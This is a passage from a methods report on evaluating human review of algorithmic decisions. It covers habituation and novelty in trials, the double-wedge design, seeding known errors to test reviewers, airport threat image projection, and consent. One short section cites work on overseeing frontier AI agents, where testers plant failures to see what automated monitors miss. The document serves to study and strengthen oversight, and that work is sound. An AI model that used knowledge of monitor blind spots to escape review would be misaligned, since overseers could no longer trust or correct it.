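In the reviewed arm, researchers can save effort by sampling overridden cases more heavily, if they also sample accepted ones and weight the results. With 10,000 reviewed cases, the assessors could judge all 490 overrides and a random tenth of the 9,510 accepted outputs. They would expect to find about 20 missed errors in that tenth, which would give an estimate of 200 for the whole arm. Chance alone could put that estimate between about 110 and 290, so the estimated capture rate could fall between 51% and 73% even if the assessors made no mistakes.

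## Which trial designs separate first reactions from settled behaviour?

The most informative designs stagger when reviewers start using the system, so that newcomers and experienced reviewers work on the same kind of cases at the same time. Simpler designs follow one group over time, so the researcher has to guess which changes came from experience. Most of these designs address novelty but do little about reviewers knowing that a study is running.

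Researchers rarely use designs that separate first reactions from settled behaviour. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance in the review by Wang and Baiocchi, only two had staggered start dates. Three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios, and in the median trial each person made 28 decisions, so many trials probably ended before anyone's behaviour had settled. The review found that 51 of the 274 trials dealt with changing behaviour, but this count is approximate because an AI tool did the search and the first reading, and the one person who checked its work changed 36 of its answers on this question.

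### Four effects of working with an algorithm

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each a difference in outcomes at the same moment between people with different histories of using the system. Suppose that in month 4 of a trial, people who have never had the system decide 90% of cases correctly. The figure is 94% for those who got it that month, 92% for those who have had it since the start, and 88% for those who lost it that month.

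The immediate effect, written δ, compares first-time users with people who have never had the system. Here it is +4 points. The habituation effect, Δ, compares people who have had the system all along with first-time users, and is −2 points. The global effect, τ, compares people who have had the system all along with people who never had it. It is +2 points, and it always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect:

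τ = δ + Δ

The skilling effect, λ, compares people who have just lost access to the system with people who never had it. Here it is −2 points, so using the system has made people worse at deciding alone.

Most trials estimate only the global effect. A global effect of +2 could come from a system that helped by 2 points throughout, or from one that helped by 4 points at first but is becoming less useful. In the second case, the agency may need to retrain its staff. If the system instead does harm at first and then helps, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic practice sessions before anyone uses it on actual cases.

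The four effects also show why a before-and-after comparison is ambiguous. Suppose the system's benefit was 5 points in month 1 and 2 points in month 4. The change splits into two parts:

τ₄ − τ₁ = (δ₄ − δ₁) + Δ₄

With the numbers above, the total change is (4 − 5) + (−2) = −3 points. One point of the loss also affects newcomers, so it must come from something other than exposure to the system, such as harder cases. The other two points come from habituation. A researcher who had followed only one group would have seen a three-point fall and could have attributed all of it to fading scrutiny.

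### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. In a stepped wedge trial, an established design in medicine, hospitals or staff start a treatment at staggered, randomly chosen dates. In the double version, people also stop at staggered dates.

A five-month trial randomly assigns each person to one of ten schedules. One group has the system throughout and one never has it. Four groups start using it in months 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively and keep it to the end. The other four have it from the beginning and lose it in those same months.

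The researcher then makes these comparisons in month 4.

| Effect | One side of the comparison | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Those who start in month 4 | Those who have never had it so far |
| Habituation | Those who have had it without a break | Those who start in month 4 |
| Global | Those who have had it without a break | Those who have never had it so far |
| Skilling | Those who stop in month 4 | Those who have never had it so far |

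In month 4, people due to start using the system in month 5 still count as never having had it, and people due to stop in month 5 still count as having had it throughout.

The skilling comparison has a control group, which the Polish study of colonoscopies without AI lacked. Because the stopping dates are staggered, changes in patients or workload would affect both groups alike.

The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which rules out most commercial AI systems unless the trial freezes a version. It also assumes that reviewers do not influence one another, which is doubtful in an office where experienced reviewers sit beside new ones and warn them about the system's mistakes. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole sites in such cases, which requires many sites.

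The length of a period matters too. In their model, a person makes one decision per period, so the immediate effect is the effect on that person's first decision. In an agency, a period would probably be a month, and the immediate effect would be an average over the first month. If reviewers settle within 15 cases, as the doctors in Arusha did, that average will miss almost all of the novelty effect, and the habituation effect will look close to zero. The researcher could avoid this by analysing each newcomer's first few dozen cases separately.

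### Why randomizing each decision can mislead

About a fifth of the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed randomized individual decisions. Dane County's bail trial worked this way, and its one judge saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases. In this design each reviewer serves as her own comparison, so differences between reviewers matter little and a trial can work with few of them.

A person's behaviour in one case can depend on the cases before it. Someone who sees the algorithm's recommendation in half of her cases may never get as used to it as someone who sees it every time. The trial then measures the effect of using the system half the time, which is not how agencies plan to use it.

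Wang and Baiocchi work out the size of the error in a simple model of growing automation bias. Each decision has two possible answers. People agree with the algorithm more often as they see more of its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations are right. In a long trial, the estimated effect on the share of right decisions differs from the true global effect by

−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

Here p is the share of decisions for which the person sees a recommendation, μ is the share of recommendations that are right, and β is the increase in agreement that comes from constant exposure, on top of any immediate increase. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the error is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the trial understates the benefit of assistance by 8 percentage points.

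Someone who sees recommendations in only half of her cases shows only half of the extra agreement, which leaves out (1 − p)β. When she switches from disagreeing to agreeing, her chance of being right goes from 1 − μ to μ, a gain of 2μ − 1. The table uses invented rates for people who would agree with the algorithm 60% of the time without seeing it and 70% of the time when they first see it.

| How often the person sees recommendations | Agreement when she sees one | Right decisions |
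|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% (by coincidence) | 58% |
| In half of cases | 80% | 74% |
| In every case | 90% | 82% |

The trial's estimate of the benefit is 16 points, but the true benefit is 24. Running the trial longer does not correct this. The error is zero at the first decision, when no user has a history, and grows as the histories of the two kinds of user diverge.

Wang and Baiocchi also model alert fatigue, in which each mistake by the algorithm makes people less willing to follow it. In this model, the per-decision trial overstates the benefit, because people who see every recommendation see more mistakes than the trial's participants do. In a third model, people learn when to trust the algorithm, and the trial understates the benefit by (1 − p)β, or 10 points with the same numbers. For simplicity, all three models leave out skilling effects. If using the system erodes people's own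 judgment, the unassisted decisions in a per-decision trial will be worse than those of people who never used it, which makes the system look better than it is.

The argument builds on *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), which compares two ways of running a trial with two identical judges. In the first, each judge sees the score in half of her cases. In the second, one judge always sees it and the other never does. Let a be the amount by which constant exposure raises a judge's readiness to follow the score, and g the average difference between the decision the score recommends and the one she would make alone. If exposure makes judges more responsive, the first trial finds a smaller effect on decisions than the second, by a·g/2. With a = 0.4 and g = 0.2, the difference is 4 percentage points.

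The first trial instead overstates the effect if judges have a limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings and respond less the more of them they see. The gap is then a·g/2 times the share of cases the score marks as high risk.

Raji and Liu then simulated these rules on the Dane County data. Changing how often the simulated judges saw the score altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows that the estimate can be fragile, but since the rules are assumptions, it does not show how the real judge behaved.

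An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial tested whether the judge's treatment of one case spilled over into later ones, and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected the kind of spillover they model. The test reshuffles which cases had the score and checks whether the order matters. But every reshuffling leaves the judge seeing the score in about half of her cases, and in their models her behaviour depends on that overall share, not on the order. If a judge ignored the score because it was missing half the time, the test would find no spillover.

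### From assistance to human review

Wang and Baiocchi compare people with the algorithm's help to people without it. A trial of human review compares people who check the algorithm with the algorithm alone, so habituation affects the result differently.

In the example above, people made the right decision in 66% of cases when they first saw recommendations and in 82% once they had settled, because they came to agree with the algorithm more often. The settled figure is well above the 58% for unassisted people but below the 90% for the algorithm alone. Of 1,000 cases, the algorithm gets 100 wrong. New reviewers would correct 30 of those but change 270 right answers to wrong ones, while settled reviewers would correct 10 and change 90. Review therefore makes decisions worse than the algorithm's own in both periods, and it does less harm later only because reviewers intervene less.

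It is too pessimistic to assume, as this invented example does, that reviewers cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones. Reviewers with some skill may start with a net gain, like the 110 errors removed per 10,000 cases in the running example. But as they agree with more recommendations, both the capture rate and the wrongful-override rate fall towards zero, and once they agree with everything, the net gain is zero. Two researchers could therefore observe the same habituation, and one could report that assistance works better with time while the other reports that review is disappearing.

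The per-decision bias also takes a different form in a trial of human review, because the cases in the automated-only arm never reach the reviewer. Every case she handles comes with an algorithmic output, as in routine work, so randomizing cases does not dilute her exposure as it did for the judge. Randomization may still halve her caseload, which gives her more time per case and slows habituation. The researcher can avoid this by giving her a normal day's work and sending the extra cases through automatically.

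A researcher could adapt the double wedge by staggering when people begin reviewing. Newcomers and experienced reviewers would get random cases from the same stream, and a third random share would go through without review. The habituation comparison would then work as it does in the original design, and the researcher could split it into captures and wrongful overrides. The stopping groups would be useful only for measuring lost skill, and they would need to decide some cases without the algorithm.

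### What the double wedge costs

Each month's estimate of each effect uses data from only some of the people in the trial. Wang and Baiocchi derive how to divide people among the groups to minimise the worst-case error summed over the four effects. For 100 people and five months, their formula assigns about 15 to never have the system, 12 to always have it, 42 to start at staggered dates and 30 to stop. In the last month, only the 27 people in the first two groups contribute to the estimate of the global effect, whereas all 100 would contribute in a trial that split people between "always" and "never".

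Wang and Baiocchi simulated the double wedge and per-decision randomization, with p set at one half, and compared their total error, which combines bias with chance variation. The table gives the number of decision-makers above which the double wedge had the lower total error.

| Size of the habituation coefficient β | Growing automation bias | Growing alert fatigue | Learning when to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
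| 0.2 | About 175 | About 5,827 | Better at every size tried |
| 0.1 | About 833 | Never in the range tried | About 260 |
| 0.05 | About 3,678 | Never in the range tried | About 1,247 |

The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. Most trials are therefore too small to justify the double wedge when the researcher wants only the global effect, unless people change a great deal. The thresholds also depend on the other settings and rise if people differ widely in how readily they agree with the algorithm.

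With per-decision randomization, a researcher cannot estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without assuming a particular form for how behaviour changes. An agency that needs to know whether its reviewers' performance declines over time should choose a design that can measure this, even if the estimate is imprecise and another design would estimate the global effect with less total error. If it has only 30 reviewers, it may do best to drop the stopping groups and use two or three start dates.

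Wang and Baiocchi do not estimate long-run effects from the double wedge design, which they say would require strong assumptions or enormous datasets, and medical trials are often small. A five-month trial therefore shows the habituation effect at five months. Estimating the steady state requires either running the trial until the curve flattens or assuming a shape for the rest of the curve, such as the exponential decay used earlier.

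### How Google measured changing habits

Some evidence for the exponential shape comes from people who see advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured whether users learn to ignore or notice the adverts beside its search results. The researchers could not just track the gap between two versions of the page over time, because seasons and other system updates moved that gap more than the slow changes in users' habits did. Modelling did not solve the problem.

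For several months, one group of users got the new version and another got the old. Then, in a "post-period", both groups got the same version and the researchers compared them again. Any remaining difference had to come from the users' earlier experience. A similar check before the trial confirmed that the groups started out alike.

A post-period can show how users have changed only after the trial has ended. To follow the change as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment. Each day, they drew a new random set of users from a very large pool that otherwise saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. On any day, they could compare these users with users who had seen the new version for weeks. Across ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves, all with the same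 learning rate.

The post-period would transfer easily to human review. After half the staff have reviewed the algorithm's outputs for three months, the agency would put everyone on review and compare the two halves over the following weeks. The daily version is harder to copy because an agency with 30 reviewers would soon have to call back the same people, and by the third or fourth time they would no longer be newcomers. Google's researchers also did not have to worry about an observation effect, since web users mostly do not know that they are in an experiment.

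### Simpler options

Many agencies will not be able to stagger start dates, but they can still exclude an introductory period from the analysis, test for a trend over time, or report the last part of the trial separately.

With an introductory period, reviewers work normally for the first weeks but the researcher does not count those cases. This makes sense if people need time to learn, as the clinicians in Nairobi did with their alerts. The researcher should fix the length of the period before seeing any results, or she could pick whichever length gives the answer she prefers. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) also supports this design, with a theoretical model of a service that changes its recommendation algorithm while users come and go. The change creates a transition period, and measurements taken during it are biased indicators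 of long-term performance.

Turnover matters for human review as well, because some of an agency's reviewers are always new. In the earlier example, a new reviewer catches 60% of errors and gradually settles at 30%, with a time constant of three months. If reviewers stay two years on average and leave at a constant rate, the staff as a whole would settle at about 33%.

The table shows how much the simple options help in the same example. It lists the capture rate each analysis would give for a group that starts together.

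| Analysis | 3-month trial | 12-month trial |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 49% | 37% |
| Without the first month | 46% | 36% |
| Without the first three months | – | 33% |
| Last month only | 43% | 31% |
| Settled rate | 30% | 30% |

Leaving out the first month of a three-month trial barely helps, because reviewers' scrutiny is still falling when counting begins. In a 12-month trial, the last month alone gives a nearly accurate estimate of settled behaviour, but an imprecise one, because it contains little of the data. If the algorithm made 500 errors over the year, about 42 would fall in that month, and the 95% interval for the share that reviewers caught would run from about 17% to 45%.

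A test for a trend can at least warn the researcher that behaviour has not settled. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows why looking at a chart is not enough. Microsoft had replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose 28%, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. Users had probably clicked in confusion, expecting the old page, and Microsoft stopped the experiment. In the chart of total clicks, however, the first day's confidence interval overlapped with almost every other day's.

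Sorting the data by how many days each person had used the page did not solve the problem, because few people had used it for many days and those who had were the keenest users. A trial of human review would have a similar problem if careless or overworked reviewers left partway through.

Sadeghi and colleagues test whether the gap between the treatment and control groups changes from the first period to a later one. In a trial of human review, this would mean comparing the reduction in errors in the first month with the reduction in the last. The automated-only arm shows whether cases got harder over time. The method is weaker when the usefulness of review varies by season, for example if December applications contain more of the mistakes that people spot easily. Staggered start dates protect against that, although Sadeghi and colleagues find that their test detects a given change more reliably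 than a staggered design with the same number of users.

If the test detects a trend, the usual recommendation is to run the experiment until the effect stabilises. If it doesn't, the researcher should check whether the test could have detected one. In the three-month example with 500 errors, the capture rate falls from about 56% in the first month to 43% in the last. A simple comparison of those two months would detect this fall only about 63% of the time, so the researcher should specify the test and its chance of detecting such a fall before the trial starts.

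### Keeping some cases out after launch

An agency can also continue the comparison after it has adopted human review. It sends most cases to reviewers and lets the algorithm's output take effect directly in a small random share. Assessors judge a sample from each group. After a year, most of the novelty has gone, and the comparison measures the value of review as the agency practises it, with its normal turnover and workload.

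To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3.9%, as in the running example, assessors would need to judge about 5,500 cases from each group. Review would on balance have prevented wrong decisions for about 60 people in the kept-out group. That may be acceptable for parking fines but not for bail. Where the law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, the agency may need their consent to withhold review, or may not be allowed to withhold it at all.

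It could instead have one group of reviewers continue deciding cases without the algorithm, like Wang and Baiocchi's "never" group. The comparison would then show whether staff do better with the algorithm than without it. It would not show whether adding staff review improves on the algorithm alone.

### What remains of the observation effect

These designs vary in what they do about reviewers who take extra care because of the study.

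| Design | Novelty that fades | Extra care that fades as people forget the study | Extra care that lasts as long as the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory period left out | Removed if the period is long enough | Removed if the period is long enough | Remains |
| Test for a trend | Detected, mixed with fading extra care | Detected, mixed with fading novelty | Remains |
| Last period reported separately | Reduced | Reduced | Remains |
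| Staggered starts or double wedge | Measured | Partly separated from novelty | Remains |
| Cases kept out after launch | Mostly gone after a year | Mostly gone after a year | Reduced if the agency uses only its routine records |

The double wedge can partly separate novelty from fading awareness of the study because the study and the system start at different times. If one person starts reviewing with the system in month 1 and another in month 4, and researchers log the second person's ordinary work from month 1, both have had the same time to forget about the study. A difference between them in month 4 should then reflect familiarity with the system. However, getting the system may remind the second person that the researchers are watching.

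These designs don't help when reviewers fear for their jobs and stay careful until the study ends, because their behaviour shows no trend and newcomers and veterans look alike.

Trials that withhold some cases from reviewers after launch come closest to separating first reactions from settled behaviour, because nothing in the reviewers' daily work shows that a trial is under way. But the researcher still has to find out which errors the reviewers missed. If a visible panel rechecks their decisions, the observation effect returns, unless the panel is a permanent part of the job. One way to avoid this is to seed errors that look to reviewers like any other case.

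## Can reviewers be tested without knowing which cases are the test?

Reviewers can be tested without knowing which cases are the test if someone hides known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the real ones. Reviewers will usually know that such tests happen, and usually ought to. If the agency keeps planting seeded errors after the trial, any extra care they prompt becomes part of normal review.

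In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose tests of this kind for AI companies, where staff review a small share of what AI agents do. Outside testers have already planted failures to see what the companies' automated monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands came close, but it used paid testers in a test environment.

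### Planting an error, step by step

The researcher first needs wrong outputs like those the algorithm produces in practice. Errors that outcome assessors find by rechecking a random sample of past decisions are a better source than errors found on appeal, because they include mistakes that reviewers approved. Errors found on appeal may be easier to spot than the rest, since someone already noticed them.

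A researcher can plant an error by replacing a correct output with a wrong one in a live case or by inserting an invented case. In a live case, the rest of the file is genuine, but she has to be sure that the output she replaced was correct. She can check an invented case in advance. She can also add invented cases with correct outputs, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override the algorithm as well as how often they catch errors. But a reviewer who tries to phone an invented applicant won't reach anyone, which can reveal the test.

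The seeding rate should be low compared with the real error rate, because frequent errors make reviewers more suspicious. In the signal-detection model used earlier, raising the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 5.5% increases the best capture rate only from 45% to 47%. But if the algorithm is wrong in only 1% of cases and seeding doubles that to 2%, the best capture rate rises from 20% to 30%, so the test changes the performance it was meant to measure.

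When the reviewer reaches the seeded case, the software logs whether she changed the output, what she changed it to and how long she took. It must also stop the wrong output from taking effect, whatever she decides. It then restores the original output and sends the case for ordinary review, preferably to a colleague, since the first reviewer may suspect something odd about it.

Finally, the researcher compares the capture rate on seeded errors with the rate on real errors, which she estimates from the assessors' sample. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeds and 45% of the real errors, the seeds are too easy. She can still use them to track whether scrutiny rises or falls from month to month, as long as their difficulty stays the same.

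Seeding is attractive because it takes little work. In the earlier example, assessors had to judge 1,441 files to place a 60% capture rate between 51% and 73%. A hundred seeded errors would place it between about 50% and 70%, and nobody has to judge them because the right answers are known.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Even 100 seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 40 of them, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%. The table assumes one seeded error in every 200 cases.

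| Seeded errors | Approximate interval around a 40% capture rate | Cases the agency must process |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% to 59% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 30% to 50% | 20,000 |
| 400 | 35% to 45% | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% | 200,000 |

Comparing two periods takes more seeds. With 100 in the first month of a trial and 100 in the last, a researcher would probably detect a fall from 60% to 40%, but would detect a fall from 60% to 50% only about 30% of the time.

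These figures also assume that responses are independent. If one careless reviewer gets 30 of the 100 seeds, the result reflects his performance more than the office's, so the researcher should spread the seeds evenly among reviewers. In most agencies, each reviewer would get too few seeds for a useful estimate of their own capture rate. Someone who catches four of ten seeds could have a true capture rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

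### Fake weapons and real ones at airports

Other industries have tested their checkers this way for years. According to Pistillo and colleagues, American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions, and the Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto its screeners' live X-ray images.

Airports call the second method threat image projection. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was a fake. If it was a fake, she has to examine the image again without it, so that it doesn't distract her from a real weapon in the same bag. Otherwise, colleagues inspect the bag.

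Airports also run covert tests, in which auditors carry real prohibited objects through the checkpoint. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared these tests with threat image projection at a European airport from July 2015 to June 2019 in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

| | Projected images | Covert tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the screener faces | A stored image inserted into a passenger's bag | A real object in an auditor's bag |
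| Number in four years | About 1.2 million | 1,184 |
| Share caught | Higher than in covert tests, and rising to around 90% | 79% |
| Feedback to the screener | Immediate | In a discussion afterwards |

Screeners who did better on projected images also did better in covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher on projected images went with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real object, which would raise a screener's detection rate from 79% to about 85%. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this result is useful evidence that scores on projected images reflect the ability to find real objects.

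But results on projected images overstate how many real threats screeners catch. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who scores 90% on projected images to find 90% of actual threats. One reason is that many of the images look fake. At one international airport, screeners judged that about a third contained visible artefacts.

The covert tests are also an imperfect measure, because their results depend heavily on how hard the auditors make them. Under the published model, an average screener at one of the checkpoints would find a hidden gun in about 82% of the simplest tests, 61% of the harder ones and 35% of the hardest. The airport's staff reassessed the difficulty of each test afterward, and may have been inclined to call a test hard because the screener had failed it. Nobody can measure the share of real smugglers' weapons that screeners find, since the missed ones go uncounted.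 An agency that reviews algorithmic decisions has an advantage here, because assessors can recheck the accepted cases for errors.

Tests with projected images also don't measure wrongful overrides. The system at this airport recorded only hits and misses on the fakes, and stopping another bag wasn't necessarily a mistake, since many of those bags broke some rule, such as the limit on liquids. Buser and colleagues point to an alternative that would also measure false alarms, in which the software shows complete, prepared pictures of bags, some with a threat and some without.

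The airport inserted a fake into 2.9% of bags, and screeners knew that the system was monitoring them. The fakes therefore affect screeners' performance as well as measure it. Airports use them partly to keep screeners expecting weapons, which otherwise almost never turn up. An agency that seeded errors during a trial and then stopped should therefore expect the capture rate to drop.

### A trial in which half the advice was wrong

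Laboratory studies of human review also plant errors, but in a much larger share of cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, each with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

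Half of the physicians got a nudge along with the advice. The nudge was a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and a traffic light whose colour was based on three language models' average confidence in that recommendation. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

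This is reasonable evidence that the nudge helped under those conditions. The score covers all of a physician's reasoning, including the diagnoses considered and the next steps proposed, so it doesn't measure how often doctors catch ChatGPT's mistakes. The traffic light may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. One of the three models that rated the advice was GPT-5.1 itself, which may readily flag an error that a researcher wrote but miss one that it would have made unprompted.

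Even a capture rate from this trial would be weak evidence about routine work. According to the trial's registration by the Lahore University of Management Sciences, each physician worked through the cases in random order in one supervised session of about 75 minutes. Random order hides which cases contain errors, but a physician who finds two in the first three cases will look hard for a third. In the signal-detection model, the best capture rate rises to 88% when half of the outputs are wrong, but the reviewer would also change 12% of the right outputs. Changing that share of right outputs in ordinary work would do far more harm than good.

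But people don't always react to frequent errors as the model predicts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review cautions against applying these figures to clinical practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

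Another difficulty is that participants may not read the advice that contains the planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan in which one group got ChatGPT's advice unaltered and the other got advice with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower, but according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the 44 participants consulted ChatGPT at all. Someone who never opens the advice avoids the planted errors without catching them, so researchers who plant errors in optional advice have to log who read it.

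### "Mystery shopping" in British guidance

In its *Human review* guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests testing reviewers covertly through "mystery shopping exercises", a term from retail, where companies send in people who pose as customers. The ICO lists these exercises under "Options to consider" rather than "Ways to meet our expectations", so an organisation can follow the guidance without running them.

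The ICO's description of these exercises is hard to follow. It says that "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI", and that this ensures the reviewer's input is meaningful. Read literally, a reviewer rejects the algorithm's output, someone gives her misleading information, and the test is whether she sticks to her judgment. That would measure firmness under pressure, but not how many wrong outputs she catches, because the test starts only after she has disagreed. The ICO may have meant that the misleading information should give a careful reviewer cause to disagree, which would be a seeded error. An organisation that wants to measure how many errors its reviewers catch should still design the test itself.

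The ICO is also revising its wider guidance, and its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), updated on 31 March, will inform a statutory code of practice. In the chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO insists that human intervention "cannot be tokenistic". Seeded errors are one of the few ways an organisation could show that its human intervention meets this standard.

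### What ordinary logs can show

Researchers can also avoid alerting reviewers by using existing records instead of seeded cases. Most case-management software already records when a reviewer opened and closed a case, which documents she looked at and whether she changed the output. If the system was in use before the trial, a researcher can compare records from before the trial was announced, during it and after it ended.

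Suppose the median review took 90 seconds before the announcement, 140 during the trial and 95 afterwards. Reviewers' awareness of the study would be a likely explanation for the extra time. If review time instead started at 140 seconds when the system arrived and fell steadily through the announcement and the end of the trial, novelty or learning would be a better explanation.

Logs measure effort, which is only part of catching errors. A reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, and an expert may spot an error in ten seconds that a novice would miss after ten minutes. Override rates are also ambiguous, for the same reason as Utah's agreement rates.

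Logs are best at proving that no review took place. Employers who used software to score job applicants told the ICO that their process was meaningfully human because hiring managers chose the candidates. However, the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. A log of opened files shows, without any test, which applications a manager never opened and so could not have checked for errors.

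An agency can also start from errors discovered later and check how the work was reviewed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether and how a person reviewed each item in a random sample of AI-generated work, then track which defects are found, how serious they are and how long they take to surface. This requires no deception and adds no work for reviewers. But the results arrive late and leave out defects that nobody finds. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work would also mislead if people choose to review the riskiest outputs.

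### Varying what reviewers are told

Another approach is to tell some reviewers they are being studied and measure the effect. The agency gives every reviewer the same general notice that it checks the quality of decisions. It also tells a random half that researchers will study their decisions over the next three months. Both groups handle the same kind of cases with the same seeded errors, and the difference between their capture rates is the observation effect. The peer-review trial at the *British Medical Journal* is the closest precedent, though its reviewers were not checking an algorithm.

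Reviewers talk to each other, so the agency may have to randomize whole offices instead of individual reviewers. Each group also needs about 385 seeded cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of seeds caught. If one case in 200 is a seed, the two groups must review 154,000 cases in all. With fewer cases, the researcher could compare the time each group spends on a case, since every case provides a measurement, not only the seeds.

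Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth developed a related method for studying people who try to do what the researcher wants, in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). The researcher tells one random group that he expects people to do more of something, and another that he expects them to do less. If these hints push behaviour in the expected direction, and at least as hard as participants' own guesses about what he wants would, then behaviour without such guesses lies between that of the two groups. Across 11 standard tasks from behavioural economics, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which suggests that such effects are usually modest, although the participants in those tasks had no job to protect.

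In a trial of human review, the hints would be about how many overrides the researcher expects. Suppose reviewers who hear that the researcher expects many catch 66% of errors and change 3% of right outputs, while those who hear that the researcher expects few catch 52% and change 1.2%. At a 5% error rate, review then removes a net 45 errors per 10,000 cases in the first group and 146 in the second. Review would still appear to help, but the size of the benefit would be very uncertain. The hints should be used only on closed or invented cases, because on live ones they could change what happens to real people.

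The method addresses only reviewers' guesses about what the researcher wants. Reviewers may also fear for their jobs or concentrate harder because someone is measuring their performance, and these effects may be the same under both hints.

### Consent, harm and the end of surprise

A fully secret test would give the cleanest estimate, but it is the hardest to justify. In the United States, federal research rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The board may also require the researchers to tell participants afterwards. An agency that plants errors purely as quality control may fall outside research rules, but it still has to obey employment and data protection law. In the UK, employers generally have to tell staff about monitoring and can justify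 doing it secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime.

The practical compromise, which airports use, is to tell reviewers before they start that the agency sometimes plants errors, why it does so and what happens to the results, but not when or where the errors will appear. Reviewers then agree to mild deception while keeping the uncertainty about which cases are tests that the method needs to work.

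The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low on projected images, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the individual, meaning that real differences between people account for 80% of the variation in scores. Reaching that took an average of 214 projected images per screener in half a year. The early study *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling data and using a large, representative set of threats. An office that plants ten errors a year per reviewer has too little data to justify disciplining anyone over the results. Doing so would also make reviewers fear the consequences, which would affect the behaviour the office was trying to observe.

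The people whose cases are seeded with errors never agreed to take part. If reviewers catch 40% of 100 seeded errors, they approve the other 60, and the software has to stop all of them. If it fails 1% of the time, there is a 45% chance that at least one person is wrongly refused a benefit or sent the wrong drug. Even if the software stops every error, the second review delays somebody's decision. Invented cases avoid both the risk and the delay, which is a good reason to prefer them where the stakes are high.

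Seeding can also change how reviewers interpret the errors they catch. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat. Similarly, a reviewer may dismiss an absurd output as another test and fail to report a real fault. Reviewers should therefore have to correct and report every error in the same way, whether or not they think it was planted.

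Test cases become familiar as reviewers see them again. At the European airport, each of the two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures of some 250 objects, and the airport replaced at least 10% a year. The average screener saw about 690 fake images a year, enough to see each object more than once. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had come to know the pictures. Airports can at least check by testing screeners with real objects. An agency can check by holding back a few new errors from the assessors' latest sample, then comparing how often reviewers catch them with how often they catch errors already in use.
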